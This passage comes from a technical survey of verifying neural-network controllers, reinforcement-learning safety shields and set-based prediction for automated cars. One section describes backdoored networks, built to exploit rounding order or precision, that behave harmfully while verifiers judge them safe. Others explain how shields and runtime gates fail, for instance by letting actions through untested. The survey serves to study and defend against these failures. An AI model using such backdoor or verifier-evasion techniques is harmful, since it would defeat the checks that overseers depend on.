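They then worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces, each with a particular last advisory. Once the advisory is fixed, the equations of motion for one second are linear and can be run backwards exactly. This gives every state the aircraft could have been in one second before entering the piece. The program runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps these states and keeps only the cells where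 the advisory matches the assumed one. It then goes back another second from those cells. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision. If every backward search runs out of cells before reaching such a state, the rounded system is safe.

The program usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided, so these were not false alarms. In one case, the system turned an aircraft back into the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind, when the aircraft was already moving out of the way. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction crossed from −180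 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of these collisions. The backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

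When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not extend to the original networks, which may give different advice inside a grid cell. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so the check could miss a collision. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks.

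The assumption about the intruder would probably fail first in real airspace, but it cannot be dropped entirely. Bak and Tran point out that no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to collide, so a useful proof has to assume some limits on what the other pilot does.

The result can also depend on assumptions about the aircraft's own pilot. The 2026 competition included VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbing or descending. The pilot can follow most advisories with slightly different accelerations, and the task requires safety under all of them. Some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, so their developers may fix a strategy in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder. With an initial descent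 rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach found the system safe with the middle acceleration and unsafe with the worst one. At 19.5 feet per second it was safe with both, but two fixed strategies do not cover every possible sequence of pilot choices.

### The reach of current tools

The controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Four tools attempted 12 tasks, which the organisers had reused from 2025. The returning tools got essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although JuliaReach was often several times faster.

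Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks, and the largest network had 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN answered 94 per cent of the questions in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), many of which had time limits of two minutes or less.

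These questions are usually narrower than whether an aircraft will ever collide. For image classifiers, a typical question is whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label. On two such networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions at 100 seconds each. On a benchmark designed to include difficult cases, it settled 38 of 60.

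The verifiers also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers therefore include networks with hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that declare them safe. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

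### Repairing a controller that fails

A failed proof does not show what to change. Blocking the last action before a collision is often too late, and retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the failed analysis to find a local repair.

ReachECO repairs controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows a longer safe continuation. Repairs for different failures may conflict because each cell can have only one action, so a solver looks for a set of changes that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original controller. If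 ReachECO returns a controller with a certificate, the controller's reachable set contains no unsafe state within the certified time.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers and proved that they would never hit a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed. The repairs also raised the controllers' average reward, the score used in training, from 2,434 to 3,861. The team then certified three controllers for a version of the spacecraft task that the competition tools had failed to solve. For the worst of the three, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. These controllers differ from the one used in the competition, so the results are not directly comparable.

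On a third task, a car controller caused no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the simulations had missed a rare danger or the over-approximation had produced a false alarm. If it was a false alarm, the repair replaced actions that were already safe. All three tasks have only a few state variables, and the researchers had to build separate motion bounds for each.

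### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives 1.

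Careful verifiers round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. For the first order of addition, this gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers. For the second, it gives exactly 1. If the verifier uses the second order and the deployed computer uses the first, the computer's output of 0 lies outside the proven bounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this problem affects interval analysis and the more advanced forms of bound propagation.

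They then built networks that exploit it by adding neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The output of these neurons depends on the order or precision of a sum, and it switches the network between normal and harmful behaviour. One of these networks was 98.11 per cent accurate in seven of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size that they tried, and 0.11 per cent accurate in the eighth. Six of ten verifier configurations failed to detect the harmful behaviour. All ten missed a switch that depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

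Two groups had demonstrated related attacks in 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software. Jia and Rinard's attack relied on the verifier and the deployed network using different precision.

These networks were designed to deceive, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the outputs very little. Even a small change can matter, though, when two advisories have almost the same score. Small numerical differences have also made counterexamples hard for the competition's organisers to judge. Since 2026, a counterexample that violates a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as proof that another tool's "safe" verdict was wrong.

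Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Szász and colleagues conclude that a proof has to include the deployment environment. If the hardware and software always perform the operations in the same order, with known precision and rounding, bound propagation that follows the same order is sound for the deployed network. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired avoid the problem because each can be represented exactly as a Boolean circuit. An analyser can therefore work with the same function that the hardware computes, although it still needs safe rounding when it calculates the physical motion.

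## Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. A proof about the current policy, like the proofs for aircraft controllers, does not cover later versions, and the agent may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore left the learning algorithm unchanged and put a gate, which they called a shield, between the agent and its environment. The shield's guarantee holds for any learner at any stage of training, because the shield's construction does not depend on the policy.

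### How to compute a shield

The construction needs a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues write the specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. A further rule limits wear on the valve, which has to keep each new setting for three seconds. For closing the valve, the rule is

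G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

where G means "at every step" and each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

The abstraction has to be sound. In it, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. It omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is supposed to learn.

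A program then combines the two inputs into a game. The agent picks actions, the environment picks any behaviour that the abstraction permits, and the agent loses if play violates the specification. A strategy that prevents overflow against every permitted behaviour also works when the environment is not adversarial, as in a real tank.

To solve the game, the program starts with W₀, the set of all states that do not violate the specification. It then removes states in rounds:

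Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action after which every possible next state is in Wₖ.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. This is a fixed point, like those that Astrée computes, except that the set shrinks instead of growing. In state s, the shield allows

{a : every possible next state after a is in W}.

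The game for the water tank has 602 states. Its shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But an agent trained with one may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The original design picks an arbitrary safe replacement. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead uses predictions to pick a safe action that also serves the task.

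Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action has a non-zero chance of leading to a violation whatever the agent does next. Any unnecessary blocking therefore comes from the abstraction, not the algorithm.

The shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. Engineers who deploy a shield would want a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when this happens and starts a backup policy.

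### A robot and a cart

A robot shares a corridor of four cells with a cart. Next to cell 2 is a nook, N, which the cart cannot enter.

```
    [N]
[1] [2] [3] [4]
```

In each turn the robot moves first, then the cart. Each can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and the specification forbids them to share a cell. The table shows the result for each pair of positions at the start of the robot's turn. "Safe" means the robot can avoid the cart forever, and a number gives the round in which the calculation removes the state.

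| Robot in | Cart in 1 | Cart in 2 | Cart in 3 | Cart in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | collision | 1 | 2 | safe |
| 2 | safe | collision | safe | safe |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | collision | safe |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | collision |

The first round removes the two states in which the cart pins the robot against an end of the corridor. The second removes, for instance, the state with the robot in 1 and the cart in 3. If the robot stays, the cart moves to 2 and pins it, and if the robot moves to 2, the cart catches it there. A fourth round removes nothing, so 9 of the 16 collision-free states remain.

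Suppose the robot is in the nook. If the cart is in cell 4, the shield lets the robot enter cell 2, since the cart can get no closer than cell 3 and the robot can then go back. If the cart is in cell 3, the robot has to stay.

If a sensor reports only which half of the corridor the cart is in, instead of its exact position, the abstraction merges cells 3 and 4 into "right". When the sensor reports "right", the cart could be in cell 3, so the shield blocks the robot from leaving the nook even if the cart is in cell 4 and the move is safe. The shield also blocks leaving when the cart is on the left, so a robot that starts in the nook never gets out. Across the nine safe states, the robot has 11 safe actions, and the coarse shield blocks 4 of them, a conservatism of 36 per cent.

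The finer shield depends on the cart moving at most one cell per turn. A cart that could move two cells would catch the robot in cell 2 from cell 4. The coarse shield would happen to keep the robot safe even then, because it never lets the robot leave the nook.

### Effects on learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Computing the shield took at most two seconds in every case for which they report a time. In the grid worlds, where the abstraction was exact, only unshielded agents collected negative rewards. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents found equally good policies, but the shielded agents found them much sooner.

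Shielding can speed up learning because an agent that proposes an unsafe action learns about both that action and its replacement in the same step. How well the agent learns also depends on how it interacts with the shield. In the larger grid world, where an opponent circled the centre, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected found the best route. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties learned a worse route.

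In *Seaquest*, the shield neither raised nor lowered the score. It required the agent to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it from surfacing without a rescued diver while oxygen was plentiful. The agent never broke either rule. The rules did not cover being hit by an enemy.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield of this kind ignores probabilities. If the cart rolled towards the nook once in a million turns, the shield would still plan for it every time. In many settings no action is free of risk, and then the set W is empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Write r(a) for the probability of a violation after action a if the agent makes the safest choices from then on, and r* for the lowest such value in the current state. The shield allows a if

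δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. If the safest action carries a risk of 2 per cent and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4 per cent.

The experiment used Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

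| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

Three or four ghosts can encircle the player, and by the time the danger is within ten steps it may be too late to escape. In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other forklifts in a warehouse. It completed 71 per cent of its runs with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit, and 16 per cent without a shield.

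Jansen and colleagues learned part of this model by watching each ghost in small mazes and counting how often it made each move, given roughly where the player was. A move they never saw a ghost make gets a probability of zero, so the model is an estimate, not an over-approximation.

Even with exact probabilities, this rule does not limit the total risk, because r(a) is the risk if the agent makes safe choices afterwards, and it may not. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A route has three stages, and the last carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. In each of the first two, the agent can take a shortcut that adds a separate 10 per cent risk. One shortcut raises the total to 19 per cent, less than double the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The shield allows the second shortcut for the same reason, and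 an agent that takes both faces a total risk of 27.1 per cent.

They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can fully repair this. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a fatal one, and the specification allows a 50 per cent risk of death. An acceptable policy can then press the fatal button in one room but not in both. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other. Allowing the fatal button in both rooms permits a policy that always kills the agent, while blocking it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy. When the specification allows no risk, this conflict disappears, and the original shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

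A shield can be made much less restrictive and still be safe. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices from an agent's log as long as the worst-case total risk stays within a set limit. On a slippery corridor beside a pit, the starting shield allowed 2 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's actions. Theirs allowed 20 per cent with a risk limit of 10 per cent, and 97 per cent with a limit of 20 per cent. By contrast, a variant of the δ rule allowed nearly every action in a power management task, and the agent reached an unsafe state 47.9 per cent of the time, in a test where the strictest risk limit was 1 per cent.

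### Sampling futures from a learned model

All the shields so far need a model that someone can analyse completely. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) drop this requirement in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume only that an expert has labelled the unsafe states. They train a world model, DreamerV3, on the experience of an agent that plays Atari games from the screen image.

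When the agent proposes an action, the shield samples 512 possible futures from the world model, each starting with that action and continuing with the agent's current policy. Each future runs for 15 steps, and a learned estimate of later violations extends the check to 30 steps. If at least 99 per cent of the futures look safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained in the world model to avoid violations takes over.

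Their aim is to ensure that an allowed action leads to a violation within the next n steps with a probability of at most 10 per cent. They prove that the estimated share of safe futures is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ (here δ is the chance of a wrong estimate), if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

The proof assumes that, in every state, the model's next-state probabilities are within total variation distance ε/n of the true ones. This means the probability the model gives to any set of next states is off by at most ε/n.

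In the experiments, ε was 0.09, so the threshold was 90 per cent (99 minus 9). With 512 samples, the formula gives only about 75 per cent confidence in each check. For 30 steps, the permitted model error is 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli did not show that DreamerV3 comes this close to the real game in every state. They call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety.

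The shield reduced violations in all five games tested, by 21 per cent in the racing game *Enduro* and by 97 per cent in *KungFuMaster*. The best scores were about the same or higher, and in *Seaquest* the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Each figure comes from a single training run per game. In *Enduro*, an older learning method with no shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The shielded *Seaquest* agent still committed 40,147 violations in 10 million steps, under rules that also counted being hit as a violation. The method learns everything from scratch, including the backup policy, so the shield guarantees little early in training.

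This method is unsound in two ways. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from 512 samples about 60 per cent of the time, and when it does appear, the shield still allows the action if no more than five of the sampled futures are bad. More samples and a stricter threshold would reduce this problem, but they would not help with an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, because it never appears in any sample. If the cart had never rolled left while the model was learning, the shield could sample a million futures and leaving the nook would be safe in all of them.

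*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk, called a backup critic, instead of a predictive model. Its formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

### Allowing for errors in the learned probabilities

A shield can also account for uncertainty in its data by over-approximating probabilities instead of states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each transition probability, which gives an interval Markov decision process, and computes the shield for the worst values in those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits meets the risk limit in the real environment. In the paper's experiments, the ranges contained the true probabilities with at least 95 per cent confidence.

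They compared their shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact. When data were scarce, that shield often missed the required safety level, while theirs met it. Their shield led to lower reward, but the reward recovered as the number of samples grew. With too few samples in one version of Pac-Man, the probability ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the required level.

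Their shield also avoids the problem of the two rooms. It gives the agent a risk budget. The agent must declare in advance how it will divide that budget among the possible next states, so if it reserves the whole budget for one room, it has none left for the other.

But samples, like the recordings of Android apps, cannot prove that no possible transition is missing. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Under the first assumption, they already have the most important part of a sound abstraction and use the data only to estimate the probabilities.

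*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) makes the first assumption too, but its agent collects the data while the shield is already operating. A cautious shield blocks actions about which it has little data, so the agent never gathers the data needed to show that they are safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield and acts at random in 5 per cent of its steps. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it deliberately violates the premise that no action bypasses the gate.

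Their results also show how much the look-ahead matters. In one test, the agent chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. With look-aheads of up to 75 steps, it took the more rewarding road and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. In another test, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well. Extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. The shield did not help in an aircraft test, where 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe with it and 7.3 per cent without it. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found a mediocre route, which looked safer than the alternatives only because there was more data on it, and that the shield then kept the agent on that route.

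### Who supplies the abstraction?

The main objection to shields is that someone has to provide a correct abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues concede this and argue that it is unavoidable, since nobody can tell which actions are unsafe without some model of their effects. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* argues that such assumptions fail in open-ended settings, which is where guarantees are most needed. It describes a delivery robot that has trained mainly in one warehouse corridor and finds a shortcut. The robot has never encountered the forklifts that use the shortcut, so its learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe.

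Defenders of shields can reply that the abstraction only has to cover what matters for safety. In Pac-Man, a full model has to record which dots the player has eaten because they determine the score, but the dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving them out reduces the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², which Jansen and colleagues then checked in pieces of about a million states. The shield for the simulated car needs even less information, only which side has a wall within 60 pixels.

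The model can sometimes be generated automatically instead of written by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that does this for a family of simulated grid worlds, including one in which an adversary tries to catch the agent. This is possible because the simulator is a program whose rules are already written down.

The reply answers the complaint about effort better than the complaint about correctness. A small abstraction takes less work to write and is easier for other people to check, but it can still omit the forklifts. Pac-Man's rules make it clear that dots are harmless, whereas someone modelling a warehouse, or a software agent whose tool calls need monitoring, has to judge what is harmless without a rulebook.

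Even a shield built on a correct abstraction needs correct observations. The *Seaquest* shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator's state. On a real submarine, those values would come from instruments, which can be wrong.

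## Set-based prediction for automated cars

In the corridor example, the cart could by definition move at most one cell per turn. An automated car shares the road with people, and no rulebook lists everything they might do. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) treats human behaviour as a set of possibilities limited by physics and traffic law. The car may proceed only if it has an escape from all of them. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested an early version on a car at Carnegie Mellon University. Their safety guarantee covered only the behaviours they had modelled, and the same limit applies to the later versions.

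### From possible behaviour to occupied space

Most driving software forecasts the few movements that each road user is most likely to make. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, points out that a car relying on such a forecast may be unable to avoid a collision when a road user does something else. A car that instead planned for every physically possible movement would have no safe way to pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because the oncoming car could swerve across the centre line.

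Set-based prediction computes every place a road user could physically reach by a given time, then removes the places reachable only by breaking traffic rules. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) assume by default that a car brakes or accelerates at no more than 8 m/s² and that a pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s. They take their traffic rules from the international convention on road traffic. For example, drivers do not reverse, do not enter lanes for the opposite direction, and keep a safe distance when they merge in front of the automated car.

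Write D(t) for the region a road user could physically reach by time t, and R(t) for the region the rules allow. The prediction is their overlap,

D(t) ∩ R(t).

If D(t) and R(t) are both over-approximations, their overlap contains every place the person could legally be. If the programmers forget a rule, R(t) is larger than necessary, so the car is more cautious, but the prediction still includes all legal behaviour. A gap in a learned model's training data tends to make its predictions too narrow, so that they omit some legal behaviour. The set-based method also doesn't need to model what drivers want, so it avoids one part of the dispute over modelling human psychology.

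People break rules, so the software checks each road user against its assumptions and drops any assumption that road user has violated. If a car travels at 30 m/s where the limit is 20 m/s, the software raises that car's assumed top speed to 32 m/s. If a driver enters a forbidden lane, the prediction for that driver no longer excludes the lane. The assumptions about other road users stay the same. To account for road users the sensors cannot detect, the software places imaginary ones at the edges of the visible area and predicts their movements in the same way.

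### Two seconds behind another car

Suppose an automated car follows another car in a single lane, both driving at the speed limit of 20 m/s (72 km/h). Under Koschi and Althoff's default limits, the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and exceed the speed limit by 20 per cent, reaching 24 m/s. Engine power limits its acceleration to 56/v at speed v, which is 2.8 m/s² at first.

| Behaviour of the car ahead | Distance covered in 2 seconds |
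|---|---|
| full braking | 24 m |
| constant speed | 40 m |
| full acceleration | 45 m |

If the car ahead is 5 metres long, it could be anywhere between 24 and 50 metres beyond where its rear bumper is now. A constant-speed forecast would place it in a single 5-metre stretch of that region.

For the car behind, the near end of the region matters most. Suppose it needs one second before it starts to brake, and then also brakes at 8 m/s². In two seconds it covers 36 metres, 12 more than the car ahead under full braking. A gap of 12 metres would just pass a check that looks two seconds ahead. At that moment, however, the rear car is still moving at 12 m/s and the front car at 4 m/s, so they would collide immediately afterwards. The check has to continue until both cars have stopped, after 45 and 25 metres, and this requires a gap of 20 metres. In general, when the rear car brakes no harder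 than the front car and is at least as fast,

gap ≥ vT + v²/(2b) − w²/(2a),

where v is the rear car's speed, T its delay and b its braking, while w and a are the front car's speed and hardest braking. If the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s², the gap has to be about 28 metres.

A 20-metre gap is half what the two-second rule taught to human drivers would require, so planning for the worst braking doesn't force the car to keep an unusually long gap here. But the bound on braking holds only while the car ahead stops with its tyres. If it hits a fallen tree, it stops almost at once, and the car behind needs nearly the full 45 metres.

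### A fail-safe manoeuvre for every plan

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, built a gate on these predictions. Their safety specification, legal safety, requires the car to avoid collisions as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The gate repeats four steps:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a manoeuvre that lasts several seconds.
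2. The gate takes the first part of it, 0.6 seconds in the experiments, and predicts the regions that other road users could legally occupy.
3. It searches for a fail-safe manoeuvre that continues from the end of this part and brings the car to a standstill in a safe place, away from intersections.
4. If both parts avoid every predicted region, the car starts the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe manoeuvre if nothing newer passes in time.

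C(t) is the space the car occupies at time t, and L(t) is the space that other road users could legally occupy at that time. A plan passes if the car stays on the road and C(t) ∩ L(t) is empty at every moment until the car stops.

The proof is by induction. The car begins parked in a safe place. Each plan that passes ends in a safe standstill. If a new plan is refused, the car keeps following the previous one, which already allows for every legal behaviour of other road users. The car therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on, whatever the ordinary planner proposes.

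Like a shield, the gate works with any planner, including a learned one. But a shield needs a decision for every state in advance, which is infeasible for traffic. Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations. The gate only looks for one safe continuation of the current situation. If it fails to find one that exists, it refuses a plan unnecessarily but doesn't let an unverified plan through.

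Checking only the first part of each proposal keeps the gate from rejecting too many manoeuvres. The predicted regions grow with time and would eventually block the whole road, so most manoeuvres cannot be verified to the end at first. They become easier to verify as new measurements rule out some possibilities.

### How often the car needed the fail-safe manoeuvre

Pek and colleagues recorded real traffic with a BMW and ran the gate on the recordings. They compared ordinary planners, and one of these ignored other road users to imitate a learning system that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. No planner caused a collision. The table shows how long the car relied on a fail-safe manoeuvre.

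| Situation | Planner that predicts likely behaviour | Planner that ignores other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn with a cyclist and oncoming traffic | 5 cycles (3 seconds) | 6 cycles (3.6 seconds) |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 3 cycles (1.8 seconds) | on and off throughout |

In a third situation, a lane change in dense traffic, the gate approved every proposed manoeuvre. At first, the fail-safe manoeuvre was to swerve back into the old lane if a car approaching from behind accelerated, but the automated car never had to use it.

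The planner that ignored everyone braked uncomfortably hard in the left turn, at up to 6 m/s², but waited less than two seconds at the intersection. In the pedestrian case it averaged 6.36 m/s, compared with 6.09 m/s for the planner that predicted likely behaviour. Pek and colleagues conclude that a sound prediction need not make a car overly cautious. The evidence for this is thin, because three short situations cannot show how often everyday driving requires a fail-safe manoeuvre, and people in a recording cannot react to a car that stops unexpectedly. The researchers also measured speed and delay, but not the share of safe manoeuvres that the gate refused.

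The pedestrian case also depended on the researchers' own judgement, beyond what the traffic rules supplied. The man was walking along the pavement and looking at his phone. Before he stepped out, they relaxed the rule against jaywalking for him, so the prediction covered his crossing from the start. Under the default rules, the prediction for someone walking parallel to the road covers only a strip along its edge. The software would have allowed for a crossing only after he turned towards the road, and by then the car might have had no safe plan left.

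This delay affects every rule that the software drops after a violation. A plan that was judged safe under the old assumptions may no longer be safe, and the car has to look for a new one. Koschi describes how the planner can reduce this risk. When overtaking, for example, the car goes through a stretch in which it can neither drop back nor finish safely if somebody breaks a rule. The planner can choose a manoeuvre that keeps this stretch as short as possible.

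### Checking the bounds against recordings

The proof assumes that people stay within the predicted regions. In conformance testing, engineers check such an assumption by comparing the model with recorded behaviour. If a recording leaves the predicted region, the model is wrong and they have to widen its predictions. In earlier work, Althoff's group found that the recorded paths of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians always stayed inside the predicted regions.

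The assumptions held less often on public roads. On 13 March 2019, a test car drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times. Koschi and Althoff report how often the software had to relax an assumption, as a share of the detected road users of each type.

| Assumption | Relaxed for |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles exceed the speed limit by no more than 20% | 0.21% |
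| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists stay in the lanes allowed to them | 31.07% |

Most violations came from noisy measurements or an incomplete map. In one situation, the map contained no lane for a cyclist beside the car, so the software dropped every rule for that cyclist. The map also lacked information about right of way, so the prediction allowed an oncoming car to turn across the automated car's path, and the software could not find a safe plan. This happened in only a few situations, and nobody was in danger because the software computed the plans after the drive. The guarantee still depends on sensors and maps being accurate within known limits, and on this evidence that assumption is likely to fail before the assumptions about physics do.

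Engineers could widen the bounds until they cover everything on record, but this would make the predictions more conservative for everyone. The software had to raise its assumed top speed for one pedestrian to 6.8 m/s, and giving every pedestrian that speed would more than triple the distance each could cover. Some of the extreme values are probably measurement errors, so the car would leave room for movements that never took place.

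Recent work tries to fit the smallest bounds that cover the data. An earlier approach, described in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024), enlarges a model's uncertainty step by step until its reachable set contains all measurements. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts from an ordinary model that predicts a single path and adds ranges of possible error to its starting state, inputs, motion and measurements. A linear program, a standard and efficient type of optimisation, finds the ranges that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while accounting for every recording.

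A model can meet several standards of conformance. Under reachset conformance, every real measurement must lie in the model's reachable set for that moment. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole. Suppose an unknown push moves an object either left or right, and the object then stays there. The reachable set at each moment contains both positions, so a path that jumps from left to right appears possible, although no such path exists. This does not matter for avoiding collisions, because a car that stays out of both positions is safe either way. Checking rules about sequences of events requires trace conformance.

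By definition, reachset conformance requires a model to contain everything the real system can do. But as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes, practical methods require containment only for a finite set of test cases, which cannot prove that the model covers all behaviour. Their guarantee for unseen behaviour is statistical and improves as more test cases are added.

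Suppose engineers set the bound on braking at the hardest braking in 1,000 recordings. If the next driver comes from the same population, the chance that they brake harder is 1 in 1,001. A car that follows 500 others a day would meet a driver who brakes harder than its model allows about every two days. Most of these encounters would be harmless, because these drivers usually exceed the bound only slightly and the gap is usually larger than the minimum. The 1 in 1,001 figure no longer applies if conditions change, for example if people drive differently around automated cars.

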